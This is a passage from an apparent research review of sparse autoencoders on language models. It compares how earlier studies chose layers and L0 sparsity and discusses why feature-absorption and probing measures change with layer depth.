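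| Karvonen and colleagues, on their own SAEs | One layer per model | Implied only |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Three layers of Gemma 2 9B | Compared ratings of selection rules, not the best L0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Implied only |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for the L0 comparison | Implied only |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B | Implied only |

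Chanin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They found that first-letter latents had the best F1 scores at L0s of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50–100 in layers 13 to 25. An L0 of 40 would therefore suit the earlier layers better than the later ones. Layers 5 and 12 are both in the earlier group, so their similar decoder-similarity estimates don't conflict with this result.

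Chanin and colleagues caution against inferring a best L0 from these results, since the scores also vary between letters. Even if the difference is real, it may not mean that later layers hold more concepts. The spelling signal may instead weaken relative to other concepts, so that its latent needs a higher L0 to be active. The absorption rate showed no obvious pattern with depth, so a fixed L0 doesn't necessarily make absorption steadily worse in later layers.

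In the Gemma Scope tests by Karvonen and colleagues, sparse probing scores rose at later layers. The dictionaries may have improved, the model may have represented the labelled concepts more clearly, or both. Ma and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemma 3 4B, where latents in the middle layers depended less on particular tokens than those in early or late layers. If the middle layers hold more varied concepts, strict sparsity could lose more there, but testing this would require varying L0 at each depth.

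A measure can also change with depth for reasons unrelated to the dictionary. The original absorption measure stops working after layer 17 because by then attention has copied the word's first letter to the position where the model answers. Removing a latent at the word itself then has little effect, whether or not the latent absorbed the letter. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing latents with a probe's direction instead of removing them.

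A probe trained on the original vectors at each layer can therefore help explain why a latent's recall falls. If the probe's accuracy stays level, the dictionary is the more likely cause. If its accuracy also falls, the model probably represents the concept less clearly. Repeating the comparison with a higher L0 at the later layer is a second check, because a difference that disappears when L0 changes is poor evidence about the model.
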